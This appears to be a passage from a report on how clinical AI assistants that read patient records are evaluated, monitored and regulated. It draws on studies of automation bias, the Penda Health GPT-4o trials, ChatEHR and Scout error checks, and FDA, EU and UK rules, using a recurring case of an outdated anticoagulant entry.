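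The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (%) | Rated correctly when it was wrong (%) |
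|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment did not involve a language model, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably soon lose its users' trust.

*The unintended negative consequences* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading language model gave them wrong advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

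*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, though that figure must refer to odds unless no more than 10% of decisions were accurate without it.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that earlier randomised studies mostly used written cases or structured tasks. Its own experiment used simulated spoken consultations, and it also reports a sign of overreliance.

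An outdated entry should be harder to catch than a wrong mammogram rating, because the radiologists had the evidence against the rating on their screens, whereas Mrs Doyle's clinician has to look for it. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A correct link to an outdated entry might well increase trust in a wrong answer too, but none of these studies tested that.

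### What doctors caught in emergency discharge documents

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint posted in October 2026, reports a trial of which errors doctors remove from AI drafts in real care. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to discharge documents built from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

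Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not approving them automatically. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. With 22 errors of each kind, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference makes sense because a doctor who has just examined a child will notice a finding she never made, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something she did write and reads like ordinary medical text. Outdated entries probably resemble the wrong expansions more than the added findings. A doctor expects to see "Atrial fibrillation, on apixaban" in a 74-year-old's chart, and other notes repeat it. Mrs Doyle's clinician may also be meeting her for the first time, so memory would help less than it did in the emergency department.

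Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, and by the 3/n rule the true rate of AI-assisted records with such a discrepancy could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the documents about equally well in both groups.

Yesil concludes that hospitals should compare the unedited draft with the signed version and measure what reviewers miss as well as what they change. But this comparison would not reveal a wrong diagnosis from an outdated entry if it appears in both versions, so someone also has to read the chart.

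Editing can also remove correct material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a study in which six Korean emergency physicians prepared discharge notes for 50 cases. The edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the model's raw drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5), though both scored higher than notes written by hand (4.03).

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence on what clinicians do with a model's advice in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. In 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its record software. Clinicians could press it to send the current visit's notes to GPT-4o and get suggestions.

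In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Nature Health, March 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%). They classed 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. In 67 of the 115, the harmful advice appeared fully or partly in the final notes. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

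Clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 917 consultations (62%). Many of these may have needed no change, since 63% of the original notes had no safety problem. The greater concern is the 362 consultations in which clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan in the original notes despite helpful advice from the model.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude from these figures that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), but the two percentages measure different things.

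The 22% appears to be the 118 consultations in which the model's advice reduced a risk, divided by all 547 whose original notes raised a safety concern. The 58% is the share of harmful advice that matched the final notes, whether the model or the clinician had the idea first. The team audited the major concerns and found that most were cases where the model failed to object, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then keeps that treatment has not really adopted the model's advice.

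That kind of failure is still relevant to Mrs Doyle, because if an assistant repeats the incorrect diagnosis already in her chart, the clinician has one more apparent reason not to correct it.

### Fewer errors in the same clinics

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version of the tool that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medications, the model reviews the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow means there is feedback the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can still keep the original plan.

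Penda randomly assigned clinicians at the same clinics to have this version or not, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%) and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors.

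The paper also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which gives the absolute rates:

1/13.9 = 7.2 percentage points, and 7.2/0.127 ≈ 57%

Raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In its *Editor's Pick*, UCSF CODEX warns that the high error rate without the tool, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. Raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as a treatment error, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

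### How both results can hold

The review counted harmful advice, while the comparison measured the balance of harm and benefit. A tool can introduce some errors and still reduce the total number of errors. In the review, harmful advice matched the final notes in 67 consultations, or about 46 per 1,000. If the later version had introduced errors at that rate, it would have needed to prevent about 118 errors per 1,000 consultations to achieve the net reduction of 72 per 1,000. Even in the review, the advice reduced a risk in more consultations (118) than those 67.

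Penda also changed how clinicians used the tool. In the new version's first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the software logged alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, against 40% in the control group.

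Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to better patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at Penda from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because failures were so rare, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Treatment plans were more often appropriate with the tool.

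A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Ignoring good advice was therefore a bigger problem at Penda than following bad advice.

None of this transfers easily to long records. AI Consult worked mainly from the notes of the current visit, so it had little opportunity to repeat a suspicion recorded years earlier. The typical patient in the 2025 comparison was also about 21 years old.

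### Releasing an assistant in stages

A hospital can limit the damage from errors that testing missed by widening access gradually.

The first stage is silent running, which Penda calls shadow mode. The model receives live data and the software stores its output, but clinicians don't see it. For a record assistant, the hospital would have to supply the questions, such as which anticoagulant each patient on a ward should take. Reviewers then compare the answers with what doctors did. They would notice an answer of "warfarin" for a patient whose doctors prescribe apixaban, but they would miss the error in Mrs Doyle's diagnosis, because her doctors and the assistant rely on the same entry and agree.

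The next step is a small pilot. ChatEHR started with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. The Louvain assistant was piloted with 28 physicians for a month. Pilots are good at revealing problems with everyday use. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that alerts arrived too late when many people used the tool at once, a problem earlier testing had not shown.

Rare errors would be hard to detect in the Louvain pilot, which produced 482 conversations. If one conversation in 200 led to bad advice because of an outdated entry, the pilot would have contained two or three such conversations, and someone would have had to recognise them.

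In the third stage, the hospital opens the assistant to most staff and checks a sample of its answers. Stanford offered ChatEHR to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025, after its executives reviewed the pilot's results.

### What ChatEHR's and Scout's checks measure

Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of ChatEHR conversations from September to December 2025 and checked the 719 summaries in them. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that the record contradicts). Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim of either kind. The rates were almost the same as in the pilot (0.74 and 1.75), where a manual review found that many errors concerned the order of events.

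An automatic pipeline produced these counts. It splits the summary and the record into 500-character passages, finds up to 200 record passages that resemble each part of the summary, and asks Gemini 2.5 Pro whether they support that part.

The claim "She takes warfarin" would pass if the search returned only the medication list. If the search also returned the note recording that the drug was stopped, the claim could pass or fail, because the judge's instructions have no rule for sources that disagree. The instructions do treat a summary as inaccurate if it turns a probable diagnosis into a definite one. So the pipeline might catch ChatEHR making that change, but in Mrs Doyle's case the probable diagnosis was already recorded as definite in the problem list.

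The published rates also cover only summaries, which made up 30% of the sampled responses, so they would not have included a direct answer to the anticoagulant question.

Some of the reported errors may be false alarms. Duke used a related method with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A hand check of 187 claims found that all 170 the judge had passed were supported, but so were 11 of the 17 it had flagged. If the same proportion of ChatEHR's flags were wrong, its 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8. This estimate is rough because the hand check covered only five outputs and the two hospitals used different judges.

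Duke's automated judge flagged the outdated claims in that sample, so automatic checks can sometimes catch them. Duke now has clinicians review each new use of Scout and adds the reviewed cases to a reference set, which it reruns when the model or prompt changes. The reruns can show that an update has made Scout worse at handling outdated entries only if the reference set includes cases with such entries.

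### User feedback

Feedback buttons are easy to add, but few people press them. About 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback, and two-thirds of it is positive. During Scout's pilot in late 2025, users rated 277 of 6,641 queries (4.2%), and 62.5% of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. At Louvain, Griot and colleagues found that feedback declined after the pilot, when the assistant opened to the whole hospital. They concluded that automated monitoring should supplement voluntary reports.

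A fall in complaints could mean that the assistant has improved or that people have stopped reporting problems. Even a high response rate would do little to reveal errors from outdated entries, because clinicians report only the errors they notice. A summary that repeats Mrs Doyle's outdated diagnosis matches the rest of her chart, so a clinician might well rate it positively.

Shah and colleagues suggest also tracking how often users open the source documents, because checking may decline as people get used to the tool. This would be useful to know, but it would count a clinician as having checked even if they only opened the warfarin entry, saw that it matched and closed it.

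### Reports of errors that reach patients

ECRI, the American patient-safety organisation, has expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. Hospitals and clinicians submit reports, which ECRI investigates before sharing its findings with the submitters. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 safety, quality, risk and compliance leaders. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected care.

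These are shares of the people surveyed, so they don't measure how often AI makes mistakes. The network won't measure that either, because it collects incidents without counting the uses that went well. It could still reveal a pattern that no single hospital would notice, such as one product repeatedly listing stopped medicines as current.

Somebody first has to connect the harm to the assistant. If Mrs Doyle took warfarin and apixaban together and bled, an investigator would probably find both on her list and ask why. If she bled on apixaban alone, the bleed would look like a known side effect of a drug she was supposed to be taking. A report would be much more useful if it included the assistant's answer, the entries it received and the entry that should have corrected it, so hospitals need to keep logs of these.

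### Looking for outdated entries on purpose

A random sample of answers includes few cases where an outdated entry matters. If 2% of questions concern a chart with a serious conflict, a sample of 100 answers will include about two such cases. A hospital could instead select answers about patients whose records list two anticoagulants, or a diagnosis followed by a negative test. A clinician or pharmacist would read each chart before seeing the assistant's answer, to avoid the bias that probably affected the NHS medication review.

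Hospitals can also use corrections to patient records to find past errors. When someone closes Mrs Doyle's warfarin entry, software could find every earlier answer that described the drug as current and send it for review. The hospital would then learn how many clinicians had read the error and whether any had acted on it. None of the hospitals described here reports doing this.

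## What regulators and hospitals require

None of the main US, EU or UK rules explicitly requires testing an assistant on long patient records with planted outdated entries, although some come close. Such a test could take clinicians 200 hours of reading for a single type of question, and many hospitals and vendors won't run one unless they have to.

### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them:

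1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a raw heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

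A company whose software meets all four can sell it without showing FDA any test results.

Most of what record assistants do can probably be exempt from FDA device regulation. FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include patient summaries, drug-allergy warnings and medication reconciliation alerts. Software that gives recommendations to patients, however, counts as a device.

A firm treatment instruction normally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. For Mrs Doyle, this exception is circular because it depends on the diagnosis that needs checking. "Continue apixaban" may be the only appropriate option if she has atrial fibrillation, but may be wrong if she doesn't. FDA also looks at the software's purpose, not each answer, so the exception would not lead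 anyone to check her diagnosis.

In one FDA example similar to Mrs Doyle's case, software can meet the third criterion if it takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from the report of a Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder, and lists treatment options in order of priority. That design would work well for Mrs Doyle, because her monitoring report shows no atrial fibrillation. But her diagnosis comes from the problem list, and FDA does not require software to trace a diagnosis back to a test.

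By contrast, software that analyses the heartbeat intervals recorded by a Holter monitor is a device, even if it only flags a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up. An assistant that rechecked Mrs Doyle's recording would therefore be regulated, while one that repeated her unconfirmed diagnosis might not be. The distinction is sensible because a clinician would find it hard to check a program's analysis of a raw signal. An assistant can still read the written report without becoming a device.

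### Reviewing the basis when the basis is a long record

The fourth criterion depends on a clinician being able to check the software's reasoning. FDA recommends several ways to make this possible, most of which are relevant to outdated entries.

| What FDA recommends | What it could mean for Mrs Doyle |
|---|---|
| State which inputs the software needs and how good the data must be | The developer could require a current medication list, but hers looks current |
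| Tell the clinician about missing, corrupted or unexpected data | A missing kidney result would count, and two active anticoagulants might |
| Base recommendations on inputs that do not omit material information | The inputs would have to include the heart monitoring report |
| Put the most relevant information first and make further detail available | The monitoring report could end up among the further detail |

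If applied strictly, the third recommendation would rule out many of the selection errors that record assistants make. The FDA also gives the example of a mammography follow-up tool that counts as a device partly because doctors can't tell which information from the patient's record it considered. An assistant that picks 20 documents out of hundreds without naming them has the same problem.

Naming the documents an answer draws on would help, but the clinician also needs to know what the other documents contain. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The same reasoning applies to long records even when the decision isn't urgent, since the clinician uses the assistant to avoid reading the record.

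The exemption is easier to defend for simple look-ups. The law only requires that the software be intended to enable a review, and a patient's record is easier to check than a risk score from a hidden formula because clinicians know how to read a medication list. In Duke's trial of Scout, staff working on ordinary charts were also faster and no less accurate. But a clinician can't check a recommendation to continue apixaban just by following a link.

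The criterion also does little to make developers test how their software handles conflicting or outdated entries. FDA recommends that developers describe how they validated the software, and says that some may need to test whether users can review the basis for its recommendations. A developer could do both using only records without such entries.

Danzis and Dworkin (2026) write in *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* that the FDA presented the guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

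### What FDA is considering for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a possible approach to devices that use generative AI. The approach would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Functions that rank higher on these scales would need more evidence.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten proposed areas for testing. One treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Others cover doses that depend on kidney function, and whether answers change when a tester rewords the question or reorders the input. Together, tests in these areas would come closer than FDA's current guidance to testing models on charts like Mrs Doyle's. But "outdated information" could mean old medical guidance rather than old entries in a patient's record.

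FDA would also judge how directive an output is by its substance. Innolitics notes that adding "talk to your doctor" would not turn an instruction into neutral information. By the same logic, describing an assistant as "not meant for medical advice" would not make an answer such as "continue apixaban" less directive.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's law firm alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Covington also notes that the new paper does not settle which functions count as devices. A record assistant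 that meets the four criteria could therefore avoid the new tests.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch covers one version of the model and one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a good argument for problems that reviewers can recognise, but it is weaker for Mrs Doyle's diagnosis because her problem list appears to confirm it.

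The FDA received more than 500 comments, and commenters disagreed about the best approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

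The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. It also asks FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

The provider groups' position has some merit because a hospital can't easily examine a vendor's model. But a vendor doesn't know how often a hospital's staff leave old prescriptions open, or which sentences its doctors copy from note to note. A realistic test needs both the vendor's complete system and the hospital's own charts, so making either side solely responsible would leave a gap in testing.

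### The end of model cards in record software

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these disclosures, called "model cards," cover who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, its training data, and its performance. Developers must also apply risk management to such tools.

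A new rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. It appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets most of it to take effect on 27 December, and the rest follows on 1 January 2027. The old duties therefore still formally apply in early December. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC proposed removing.

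According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued when it proposed the change that nobody had demonstrated the clinical usefulness of model cards. ONC also expects that less paperwork will give developers more time for what hospitals need and increase competition. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the whole rule is projected to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, expects several of the changes to benefit both developers and healthcare providers.

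However, according to a Mondaq article about the proposal, the model cards are among the few federal transparency safeguards for healthcare AI.

Losing the cards probably matters little for outdated entries, because the cards report how a tool performs in general, not on charts like Mrs Doyle's. Losing the risk-management duty could matter more, because a developer who must consider what could go wrong has a reason to think about a stopped medicine that is still marked active. But that duty covers predictive tools, and it is less clear that it ever applied to an assistant that only summarises charts.

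ONC also wants future rules to let software access more of the record through FHIR and do more than read it. Wider access could bring in useful outside reports but also more conflicting entries, and an assistant that can write to the record could add its own errors.

### The EU and the UK

EU law has no general exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body normally has to assess it before sale. Software that only stores records or runs simple searches is not a device. An assistant that recommends an anticoagulant dose could therefore need independent assessment in the EU but not in the US.

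The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with foreseeable hazards. It doesn't mention outdated medication lists, but they are foreseeable, so an assessor could reasonably ask how the assistant handles them. Hospitals that build devices for their own use can avoid the outside assessment if they meet certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs and that they review experience from clinical use and correct problems.

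The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Three of them bear on misleading records:

- **Human oversight (Article 14):** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output.
- **Input data (Article 26):** An organisation that uses the system must ensure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
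- **Robustness (Article 15):** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the environment where it operates.

The duty on input data may help Mrs Doyle least, because her old warfarin entry is relevant to a question about anticoagulants but still wrong. The robustness duty comes closer to requiring tests with conflicting entries, because these are inconsistencies in the assistant's working environment. How much testing it leads to will depend on the technical standards and the assessors.

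These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also uses software's intended purpose to decide whether it is a medical device. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats summarising with generative AI as likely to be a medical device function, and a record assistant does much the same thing with older text.

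England also has a safety standard, DCB0160, for organisations that introduce health software. An NHS hospital has to keep a log of hazards, record how it controls each one, and have a qualified clinician oversee the work. "The assistant reports a stopped medicine as current" would be an obvious entry, and the hospital would then need evidence that its controls work. The hospital has to identify hazards itself, so a team that hasn't considered outdated entries could complete the process without testing for them.

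### What hospitals ask for themselves

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The voluntary guidance encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool, to check that it suits local patients, and to monitor it after launch. Because the guidance covers every kind of healthcare AI, from scheduling software to image analysis, a hospital could follow it without testing how a tool handles conflicting entries in a chart.

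Lubell reports in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* that health system leaders want governance and clean data in place before they add more AI tools. Closing Mrs Doyle's warfarin entry, for example, would remove one possible cause of error by the assistant. But a hospital can't correct every old diagnosis before it buys an assistant, so it also needs to know how the assistant handles the entries that remain.

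A particular hospital can't answer that question from vendors' own results. MarketScale's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare is getting wired into Epic* reports that clinicians rated OpenAI's responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings. MarketScale advises hospitals to repeat the validation with their own note templates, medication workflows and mix of specialties. That is sensible, because the overall figure doesn't show how the product handles outdated entries.

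The advice matters more for ChatGPT for Clinicians than for a plain search tool. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that the Epic connection can track changes in a patient's medicines and highlight unresolved follow-ups. Those changes are harder to track correctly when a stopped drug is still marked active.

Even if no regulator asks for evidence, a hospital could require the vendor to support tests before it signs a contract. The tests would plant conflicting or outdated entries in the hospital's own charts, and the hospital would set the failure rate at which it would refuse to go ahead. The contract should also require notice before the underlying model changes, so the hospital can repeat the tests. The FDA is already asking device makers how contracts and technical controls could help them detect such changes, and hospitals that buy unregulated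 assistants have the same problem.
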